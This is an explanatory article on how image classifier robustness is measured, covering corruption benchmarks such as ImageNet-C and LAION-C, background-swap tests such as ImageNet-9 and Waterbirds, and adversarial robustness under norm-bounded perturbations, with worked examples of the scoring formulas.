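# Measuring the robustness of image classifiers separately: corruption, background change and certified adversarial robustness

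## What does robustness mean for an image classifier, and why is it measured in separate ways?

An image classifier's robustness is how well it maintains its accuracy on images that differ from its training images. An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "pelican" or "fire truck". Developers train the network by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, on a large set of labelled images. They then count its mistakes on a test set of images not used in training.

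Most of the experiments use ImageNet or CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images. The version of ImageNet that has been standard since 2012 has 1,281,167 training photographs, 50,000 validation photographs and 100,000 test photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The organisers kept the test labels hidden, so robustness studies generally use the validation images. CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as "bird" (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528.

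The basic score is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. It predicts performance on new images well only when they resemble the training set, and often they do not. A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model trained on and those it meets in testing. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives everyday examples, such as a tumour detector used at a new hospital or an animal classifier used with camera traps in new places.

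Images can differ in countless ways, so calling a classifier "robust" is incomplete without saying what stays stable and under which changes. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, cites Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness as the relative stability of some target, such as a model's performance in use, under specific interventions. Papers on image classifiers have not always specified these details. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, noted that many authors wrote "robustness" when they meant only resistance to deliberate attack.

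### One photograph, three changes

Take a photograph of a gull on a lake, which a classifier correctly labels "bird".

A corruption is a degradation of the image, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, chosen without reference to the model being tested. Hendrycks and Dietterich, for example, generate fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which produces random cloud-like textures, and they give every image its own fog cloud. In a photo of a gull, the fog fades the bird's outline and lowers the contrast. Because the fog doesn't depend on the classifier, the same foggy photo can be used to test any other model.

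The next change is to the background. If we cut the gull out of the clear photograph and paste it onto a picture of a street, the bird is as sharp as before, but the lake is gone. Whether this matters depends on which parts of the image the classifier was using. Core features are the image content that makes the label true, here the beak, wings and plumage. Spurious features, such as the water, only tend to accompany the label. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, express this in terms of probability by saying that, given the core features, the label is independent of the spurious ones, so someone who has seen the whole bird learns nothing more about its identity from the lake.

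That definition works better when the bird is clearly visible. If the bird is half hidden, the lake is real evidence, and people use such context too. Relying on the background is a problem when the bird is in plain sight. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this problem with Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto scenes of water or land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images had a waterbird on land. A network with ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Researchers still use the dataset, for instance in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

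For the last change, an attacker alters the picture of the gull on its lake in clear weather. The attacker uses the network's parameters to compute whether raising or lowering each number in the image would push the output towards a wrong label, then shifts every number slightly in that direction. The picture looks the same to a person. This is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels chosen to make a particular model fail. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of that time, gave to a photograph. They shifted each number by no more than 1/255 of the range from black to white, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

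### Norms and norm balls

A test of adversarial robustness has to limit how the attacker can change the image, because an attacker who could repaint all of it could always fool the classifier. The threat model is the set of changes the attacker may make, usually all changes up to a given size. A norm is a rule for computing that size.

Most papers use one of two norms. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value. The l-infinity norm is the largest change in any single value. For example, with a grey image of three pixels, one attacker might have an l2 budget of 3 and another an l-infinity budget of 2.

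| Change to the three pixels | l2 norm | l-infinity norm | Within l2 budget of 3? | Within l-infinity budget of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | yes | no |
| (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 2 | yes | yes |
| (2, 2, 2) | 3.46 | 2 | no | yes |

The images within the budget form a norm ball around the original. For three pixels, the l2 ball is round and the l-infinity ball is a cube. These shapes lead to different attacks. Under l2, changing one pixel more leaves less of the budget for the rest, whereas under l-infinity, as Moayeri and colleagues point out, changing more pixels uses no more of the budget as long as no single change exceeds the limit.

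A common l-infinity budget for ImageNet, also used in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), is 4/255. It allows each of an image's 150,528 pixel values to change by up to four steps out of 255. If all of them change by the full amount, the l2 norm of the change is about 6.1 (with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1), so l-infinity and l2 budgets can't be compared without converting one into the other.

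The ball is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopted the l-infinity ball for that reason and left fuller notions of visual similarity to later work. The foggy gull and the gull in the street both lie outside the ball, because noticeable fog changes many pixels by far more than 4/255 and a new background replaces most of the picture.

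### The three quantities side by side

Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label and $D$ the distribution of labeled test images. Clean accuracy is $P_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(x)=y)$. Each kind of robustness changes this expression differently.

Corruption robustness is average accuracy over a set $C$ of corruptions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(c(x))=y)\big]$$

The background gap is the accuracy lost when the background stops matching the label:

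$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(s(x))=y)-P_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(r(x))=y)$$

Adversarial robustness is worst-case accuracy over a norm ball of radius $\varepsilon$:

$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon\big)$$

The corruption formula comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich, and $C$ is usually taken from their test set, ImageNet-C. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) still uses the formula, with 19 corruptions at five severities each.

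In the background formula, $s$ denotes pasting the object onto a background from another image of the same class, and $r$ denotes pasting it onto one from a random class. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues introduced this difference and the ImageNet-9 set of edited images in *Noise or Signal* (2020). Both terms involve cutting and pasting, so any harm from clumsy edges largely cancels out. A low gap is good, whereas high values are good for the other two quantities.

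Versions of the adversarial formula differ. Hendrycks and Dietterich write it as a minimum over $\delta$ of the accuracy on the whole test set, which, read literally, would apply the same change to every image. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker choose a separate change for each image. The formula above does the same, as do attacks in practice.

### Average against worst, measured against proved

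If the classifier labels the gull correctly under 60 of 75 corruptions, the gull contributes 0.8 to the corruption score. Under the adversarial definition, the gull contributes zero if the classifier gets even one point in the ball wrong, however many others it gets right.

The gap between the average and worst case is very large for images because they contain so many pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of those values. Suppose there are $n$ values with weights of equal size $m$, and each value changes by $\varepsilon$. If the directions of change are random, their effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. An attacker who matches each direction to the sign of its weight moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This is $\sqrt{n}$ times as much, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10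 image and 388 times for an ImageNet photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

Worst-case accuracy is also harder to establish. A corruption benchmark or a set of swapped backgrounds contains a finite number of images, and the tester runs the classifier on all of them. With a budget of 4/255, each of the 150,528 values in a photograph has up to nine possible settings, and the number of permitted images has more than 143,000 digits. Nobody can try them all, so testers run an attack, which is a search for a harmful point. When the attack succeeds, the question is settled for that image. When it fails, a better attack might still succeed. Accuracy under attack, the share of test images still classified correctly after a specified attack, can therefore only overstate the true worst-case accuracy.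 A certificate, which is a mathematical proof that the prediction stays constant within some distance of the image, errs in the safe direction:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{worst-case accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}$$

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is training on images that are under attack during the training itself. At each step the training program takes a batch of images, attacks them using the network in its current state, and adjusts the parameters so that the network gives the altered images their original labels. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

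$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $S$ for the threat model and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker maximises, the developer minimises. The developer has to choose $S$ beforehand, so the method aims at one particular set of changes.

An early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues shows that how pixel changes are chosen matters a great deal, even when their size is the same. The attack could change each pixel in images of handwritten digits by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 (an l-infinity budget of 0.25). A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. Adversarial training cut this to 17.9%, but training with random noise, which added or subtracted 0.25 at every pixel, left the error at 86.2%. The attack took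 only one step, so the 17.9% understates the error that stronger, multi-step attacks would cause. The result for random noise is more secure, because that training barely helped even against this weak attack.

### Why transfer needs an experiment

The three tests measure different things, and their definitions don't imply that good results on one will carry over to another. A classifier that answers "bird" whenever it detects a large expanse of water might cope well with tiny pixel changes and with noise that ruins the detail of plumage, yet it would fail on a gull in a street. A classifier that relied only on the fine texture of feathers would have the opposite profile, recognizing the gull in the street but failing in fog.

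Both examples are extreme, and real networks might still improve on all kinds of robustness at once. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued from theory and experiment that errors under random noise and errors under attack are two manifestations of the same phenomenon, so robustness to attacks and robustness to corruption should improve together. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) concludes more cautiously from the literature that the two do not necessarily transfer to each other. Beyond attacks, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that methods that worked against synthetic changes brought little or no consistent gain on shifts in real photographs.

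In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured all three kinds of robustness in 11 adversarially trained ImageNet models and 11 ordinary counterparts, dividing the attack and corruption scores by clean accuracy. The average score under attack was 0.12 for the ordinary models and 0.52 for the adversarially trained ones. The corruption score was slightly lower with adversarial training (0.62, down from 0.66), as was the score for relying on the object instead of the background (0.93, down from 0.94). With so few models, neither of these small falls is statistically significant, so the comparison shows a large gain against attacks, which the training targeted, and no detectable gain on the other two measures.

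## How is robustness to corruption measured, and does the test still work?

To build ImageNet-C, the usual test set for corruption robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich ran each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs through 15 types of corruption, in four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, common in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, stray pixels of the kind that bit errors cause.
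- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type of corruption has five severities, from barely visible to strong enough to almost destroy the picture. That makes 75 versions of each photograph and 3.75 million test images in total.

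Under the test's rules, developers may train on ImageNet and any other images, but they should not train on the 15 test corruptions and must say so if they do. Earlier experiments had found that a network trained on one kind of blur does not necessarily handle other blurs, so training on the test corruptions would raise the score without making the network more robust in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four more corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation. Papers that report 19 corruptions include these four.

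### Mean corruption error, with a worked example

Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each error by that of a reference model, AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

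The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these ratios over the 15 types, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

Relative mCE uses only the errors that the corruption adds. It subtracts the error on clean images at every severity before dividing:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 \big(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^5 \big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

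This example uses an invented model with a clean error of 20% and a test with only two corruption types. The AlexNet figures below are real, and AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%.

| | Gaussian noise | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error at severities 1 to 5 (%) | 40, 55, 72, 88, 95 | 24, 28, 33, 39, 46 |
| Sum for the model | 350 | 170 |
| Sum for AlexNet | 443 | 282.5 |
| Corruption error | 79.0% | 60.2% |
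| Added error, model (sum minus 5 × 20) | 250 | 70 |
| Added error, AlexNet (sum minus 5 × 43.5) | 225.5 | 65 |
| Relative corruption error | 110.9% | 107.7% |

The model's mCE is 69.6, the average of 79.0 and 60.2. Its relative mCE is 109.3. It makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its accuracy falls more than AlexNet's when images are corrupted.

### Why the two scores can disagree

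Real networks of the 2010s followed the same pattern. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, had an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. Its relative mCE was above 100 because corruption raised its error slightly more than AlexNet's. AlexNet's error rose 35 points, from 43.5% on clean images to an average of about 79% across the corruption types, while ResNet-50's rose 37 points, from 23.9% to about 61%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the progress on corrupted images between the two networks came from better accuracy in general. Some larger networks of the time did improve on both scores, such as ResNeXt-101, which had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

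mCE is the better guide for someone who has to sort foggy photographs, because they care about the total number of mistakes. Relative mCE is more useful for finding out whether a new design handles fog better than its clean accuracy would predict. However, a network that guesses at random among 1,000 labels gets a seemingly perfect relative mCE, close to zero, because corruption barely lowers its accuracy.

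Relative mCE also gives some corruption types much more weight than others. AlexNet's error rises by 13 points under brightness changes but by almost 49 under impulse noise. One extra point of error therefore adds 7.7 points to a model's relative score for brightness but only 2 for impulse noise. SqueezeNet, a small network with about AlexNet's clean accuracy, got a relative corruption error of 229 for JPEG compression, which did much to raise its relative mCE to 117.9.

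Papers also use the name "mCE" for different quantities. *ODF-Net* (2026) defines it as 100 minus the average accuracy on corrupted images, with no reference model, and warns that the result cannot be compared with the AlexNet version. By that definition, ResNet-50 would score about 61 instead of 76.7.

### Overlapping corruption types

An average over 15 corruption types treats each type as a separate test. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) checked whether the types are separate. They trained identical networks, each on images with one corruption mixed in, and measured how much training on one corruption helped with another.

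Their robustness score $R_c^m$ is model $m$'s accuracy under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. Let $m_1$ be the network trained with corruption $c_1$, $m_2$ the network trained with $c_2$, and $m_0$ one trained on clean images only. The overlap between the two corruptions is

$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{m_0}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{m_0}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{m_0}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{m_0}}\right)\right\}$$

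Each fraction is the gain from training on the other corruption divided by the gain from training on the tested corruption itself. Suppose that training on blur brings 25% of the gain against noise that training on noise would bring, and that training on noise brings 35% of the gain against blur that training on blur would bring. The overlap is then 0.30. Two identical corruptions have an overlap of 1.

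The three kinds of noise overlapped strongly. All the corruptions that damage fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlapped, but less strongly. Eight of the 15 types (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) accounted for most of the overlap, so the average over all 15 counts the benefit of a method that helps with fine texture many times. Laugros and colleagues found that ANT, which trains a network on noise that a second program learns to make as harmful as possible, lowered ResNet-50's average corruption error by 21 points on those eight types and by 5 on the other seven. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image, lowered it by 15 and 8. Over all 15 types, ANT has a slightly lower average error than AugMix, roughly 64 against 66, although AugMix is better on the seven types outside the overlapping group.

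They also looked for corruptions that did not overlap with any of the 15, and found two. One covers the edge of the picture with a plain border, and the other covers a square patch of the picture. Three of the four "robust" networks they tested did worse on these than an ordinary ResNet-50. On the covered square, for example, the ordinary network had a corruption error of 63 and ANT had 71.

Whether the imbalance is a flaw depends on how often each corruption occurs in use, which the weights should in principle match. Four kinds of blur may be about right for a hand-held camera. But ImageNet-C's equal weights aren't based on any such count, so a small difference in mCE between two methods means little without the scores for each corruption type.

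### Training images that resemble the test images

The rule against training on the test corruptions is also weaker than it looks. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks with various augmentations (random alterations of the training images), none of which included motion blur. Networks trained with geometric alterations did much better on motion-blurred test images than a network trained on clean images, while colour changes did not help. The training program had overlaid several shifted copies of the same picture, which looks much like a blur.

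To measure this resemblance, they took a normally trained network and recorded the output $h$ of its last hidden layer. An alteration $t$ is then described by the average change it causes there, $\phi(t)=\mathbb{E}_x[h(t(x))-h(x)]$. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption $c$ is the distance from the corruption to the nearest of many sampled augmentations $a$:

$$d=\min_{a}\ \big\lVert \phi(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[\phi(c)]\big\rVert$$

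The measure uses the nearest sample instead of the average because a network can learn from a few examples. When a network was trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of training images with impulse noise had fallen almost to zero.

They then trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the distance predicted the error well, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

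If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C by the same kind of measure, and set the severities so that the new set would be about as hard for an ordinary ResNet-50 as the old one. The resulting set, ImageNet-C-bar, includes checkerboards, sparkles and concentric waves. The researchers fixed the selection before looking at how any augmentation method performed on it.

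| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain over ordinary training, old set | Gain, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images. On ImageNet-C it looks as good as AugMix, but on the new set it loses nearly all of its advantage, while the broader methods keep more than half of theirs. Five networks whose robustness does not depend mainly on augmentation showed no consistent rise in error on the new set, so it isn't simply harder.

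Mintun and colleagues liken the 15 corruptions to a very small test set. Researchers normally hold back some test images so nobody can tune a method to them, and some corruption types should be held back too. The four extra types that came with ImageNet-C cannot serve this purpose because they are too similar to the other 15.

### ImageNet-C scores in 2026

ImageNet-C still distinguishes between networks trained only on ImageNet, and they are far from solving it. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an mCE of 76.7 for ResNet-50 with its original training, the same as in 2019. Modern training, with stronger augmentation and better optimisation, lowers this to 66.5. ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional network from 2022, scores 53.6. It still misclassifies roughly 40% of corrupted images, compared with 16% of clean ones.

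Their own method works on the first stage of a network, early in training. It compares each filter's output on clean and corrupted images, keeps the filters whose output changes least, and replaces the rest with flipped, transposed or reshuffled copies of the ones it kept. With this method, ConvNeXt-base's mCE improved to 50.7, but its clean accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.9%.

Yang and colleagues also tested on ImageNet-C-bar, and their results show that the 2021 warning still applies. The new method improved ConvNeXt-base on both sets. For a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, it improved the mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8 to 68.1 but slightly worsened the score on ImageNet-C-bar, from 74.8 to 75.4. On ImageNet-C alone, the gain of almost five points would have looked like a general improvement in corruption robustness.

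### Corruptions that are already in the training data

The rule about training data assumed that a developer knows which corruptions the training images contain. That was reasonable for ImageNet, but many newer models are trained on hundreds of millions of images collected from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. People upload out-of-focus photographs, websites compress images to save space, and nobody removes all of these images before training. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model was trained on similar corruptions.

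*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that vision-language models, which take an image and a text and answer in words, are fairly robust to many common corruptions. It offers the same explanation, that their training data are presumably full of such corruptions.

However, familiarity doesn't make every corruption harmless. CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions, classifies a picture by comparing it with the name of each class. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy averages 25.7% across the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, with 55.0% under brightness changes and 13.0% under Gaussian noise. Li and colleagues found averages near or above 60% for the models they tested, but most of those models had further training on ImageNet's labels, and part of the comparison used 16 broad classes instead of 1,000. *SwordBench*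 (2026) found that only Gaussian and shot noise consistently lowered accuracy across different networks. It left out the highest severity, at which the corruption often hides the object altogether.

Some ImageNet-C corruptions now cause web-trained models little trouble, while others still cause a great deal. A single average can't show whether a model scored well because it saw similar corruptions in training or because it can handle new ones.

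### Vision-language models under corruption

Recent tests of vision-language models also cast doubt on ImageNet-C's severity scale, which is based on the assumption that a picture that looks worse to a person is harder for the model. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested this assumption on 11 openly available models with 49 kinds of alteration in 133 settings. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, a strong reduction in brightness lowered the accuracy of nine of the models by an average of 1.6 points. Mild glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels and is hard to notice, lowered it by 8.1 points. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and stretching the image.

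Comparisons between types of corruption depend on what the testers decided to call "mild" and "strong". This matters less within a single type, but there too the harm didn't always increase with severity. Mild glass blur did more harm than medium, and medium more than strong. Saxena and colleagues suspect this happens because these models cut an image into small square patches before processing it, so shifting pixels around damages the patches more than darkening them does. They didn't test this directly.

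Removing the image lowered the models' accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions that depend more on knowledge and reasoning. A small loss under corruption on MMMU-Pro can therefore mean that the model was hardly using the image. Qwen3-VL-4B even scored about half a point higher there with corrupted images, but this amounts to fewer than three of the 532 questions, so it is probably chance.

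Saxena and colleagues also computed an mCE for this test, but they replaced AlexNet with new reference models. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B scores 62.9 relative to Gemma-3-12B. This score isn't comparable to ResNeXt-101's 62.2 on ImageNet-C, which is relative to AlexNet.

A drop in accuracy can also understate the damage, because some answers change from wrong to right. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tracked the answers of 13 models to 849 multiple-choice questions, under 19 corruptions at five severities. Across all the clean and corrupted pairs:

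| Answer on the clean image | Answer on the corrupted image | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 39.9% |
| right | wrong | 12.0% |
| wrong | right | 4.8% |
| wrong | wrong | 43.2% |

Accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average. The models lost correct answers on 12% of the images, almost a quarter of those they had originally classified correctly, but some wrong answers happened to become right, which partly offset the loss. Sui and colleagues interpret most of these corrections as instability, because they became more common as the corruption got stronger, while the losses grew even faster. They also report that models often kept a right answer but assigned it less probability, though the average change was small, about 0.02.

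These percentages don't apply to ordinary questions, because Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions and kept only those on which three small models changed their answers under corruption. Random samples have the opposite problem, because most of the answers in them don't change. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 images that two models, one about 15 times the size of the other, had both handled correctly. Each model lost three points, and that is too few changed answers to tell whether size matters.

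### LAION-C: six new distortions

Li and colleagues wanted corruptions that even web-trained models would not have practised on, and for that they had to make them very artificial. Their test set, LAION-C, has six:

- Mosaic: the program divides the picture into a grid and replaces each tile with a different small picture of about the same colour.
- Glitched: it shifts strips of the image sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
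- Vertical lines: it redraws the picture as short, bent vertical strokes.
- Geometric shapes: it covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers: it pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard: it makes the cells of a 14 by 14 grid alternately lighter and darker.

They applied these at five levels to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, which gives 131,040 images. They grouped ImageNet's labels into 16 broad classes, such as "dog", "boat" and "chair", because people can't choose among 1,000 labels in an experiment.

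There is some evidence that LAION-C's distortions are new to the models. A standard measure of distance between image collections, which compares the features that a network computes from them, gave about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Models also find LAION-C harder, but that alone proves little, because Li and colleagues set the distortion levels so that either people or one particular network would be reduced to guessing at the highest level. The difficulty does help to tell models apart. Among nine models trained on web data, accuracy on LAION-C had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on older test sets. For 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, the rankings on the two tests agreed only moderately.

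A large web-trained network, ViT-H, was trained further on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions, to check whether distorted images still contain enough information to be classified. Its accuracy rose sharply, as the table below shows, so the distorted images do contain information that a network can learn from. At the highest levels, mosaics and stickers may still be too hard, since accuracy on the strongest mosaics rose from 14.7% to only 47.7%. The retrained network does not count as a robust model, because it was trained on the same distortions used in the test.

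### People against models

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The people sat in a dark room, saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. After a warm-up with different distortions, each person did 600 trials, for a total of 11,400.

| Distortion | Best person (%) | Best model (%) | ViT-H before extra training (%) | ViT-H after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
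| Mosaic | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical lines | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |

The "best model" column covers the 18 models with detailed published scores, tested without extra training on the distortions. The best person and the best model are close on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, but the best model is far ahead on the other three distortions. Averaged over all six, the best people reached 55.2% and the average person 47.0%, while the best single model, EVA-G, reached 67.5%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%.

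Comparing the best person with the best model favours the models somewhat. Each person apparently worked with only two of the distortions, so the best person for a given distortion was the best of about six, while the best model was the best of 18. That could easily explain a difference of three points but not one of 40, so the models' lead on shapes and checkerboards is real. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich called the image classifiers of the day "decidedly subhuman" on corrupted pictures, but that no longer holds for the best models on these distortions.

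### Could the models be using the background?

Li and colleagues measured how much of the object the stickers and shapes cover, and found that it is more than 60% at the lowest level and more than 90% at the highest. Some models still chose the right class when almost none of the object was visible. Li and colleagues think that these models very probably use what remains of the background. For example, a strip of water between the stickers would be enough to make "boat" or "fish" a good guess.

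Another possible explanation they mention is that the EVA models learned partly by filling in hidden parts of images, which may have prepared them for covered objects. The scores support this only in part. BEiT v2, which was trained similarly, did well on stickers, at 43.8%, but reached just 11.8% on geometric shapes, which hide about as much.

Their mistakes also suggest that models and people classify images differently. Li and colleagues compared which images models and people got wrong, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means mistakes on exactly the same images. Agreement stayed below about 0.45, even for models as accurate as people.

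If the background explanation is right, relying on spurious features raises a model's score on LAION-C. The benchmark can't show whether this happens, because its distortions cover the object and background together, and Li and colleagues don't determine which visual cues the models use. Testing the explanation requires images in which only the background changes.

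## How is reliance on the background measured?

The most direct way to measure reliance on the background is to keep the object and change everything around it. Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9 to do this. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each combines many of ImageNet's narrow classes ("bird" covers 52), and the test set has 450 photographs per broad class.

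To find the object, they started from bounding boxes, the rectangles that people had drawn around objects in many ImageNet photographs. A program called GrabCut then traced the object's outline. For the test set, Xiao and colleagues also looked through the results by hand and removed images in which GrabCut had missed the object or kept much of the old background. These are the main versions of the test set:

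| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Background only | replaced with a repeated strip of the background | unchanged |
| Object only | unchanged | black |
| Same-class background | unchanged | from another image of the same class |
| Random-class background | unchanged | from an image of a random class |
| Next-class background | unchanged | from the next class on the list, so always a mismatch |

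In the background-only images, a plain repeated strip fills the hole left by the object, because a neural network used to fill it might have put the object back. Such a network could learn, for example, that the missing piece of a flower picture usually contains an insect.

### Calculating a background gap

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original images correctly, 82.3% of images with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% of images with random-class backgrounds. Its background gap is 82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 points.

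Comparing the random-class images with the originals would have given a drop of 19.9 points, more than three times the gap. Accuracy falls by the other 13.9 points even when the new background comes from the right class. Some of that loss comes from the editing, which leaves rough edges and scraps of the old background. But some of it may be real reliance on context, because a same-class swap can still move a pelican from the sea to a forest. The gap therefore measures only how much a model relies on what the background reveals about the broad class.

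Among the ten networks tested, the gap ranged from 6.0 to 22.0 points, with AlexNet's the largest. The ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had a gap of 6.0 points, while one trained only on photographs from the nine broad classes had a much larger gap of 14.3. Xiao and colleagues tested two possible explanations for this difference. Training with narrower classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and training with more images had no noticeable effect, so most of the difference remains unexplained.

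### What ImageNet-9 showed

Backgrounds alone contain enough information for networks trained only on them to classify roughly 40 to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Networks trained on ordinary photographs of the nine classes did about as well on background-only images (42 to 46%), but those trained on all of ImageNet reached only 12 to 21% on them. This last result gives little support to the idea that a classifier can score well on covered objects from the background alone. Larger web-trained models, such as those that did well on LAION-C's stickers, may be better at classifying from backgrounds.

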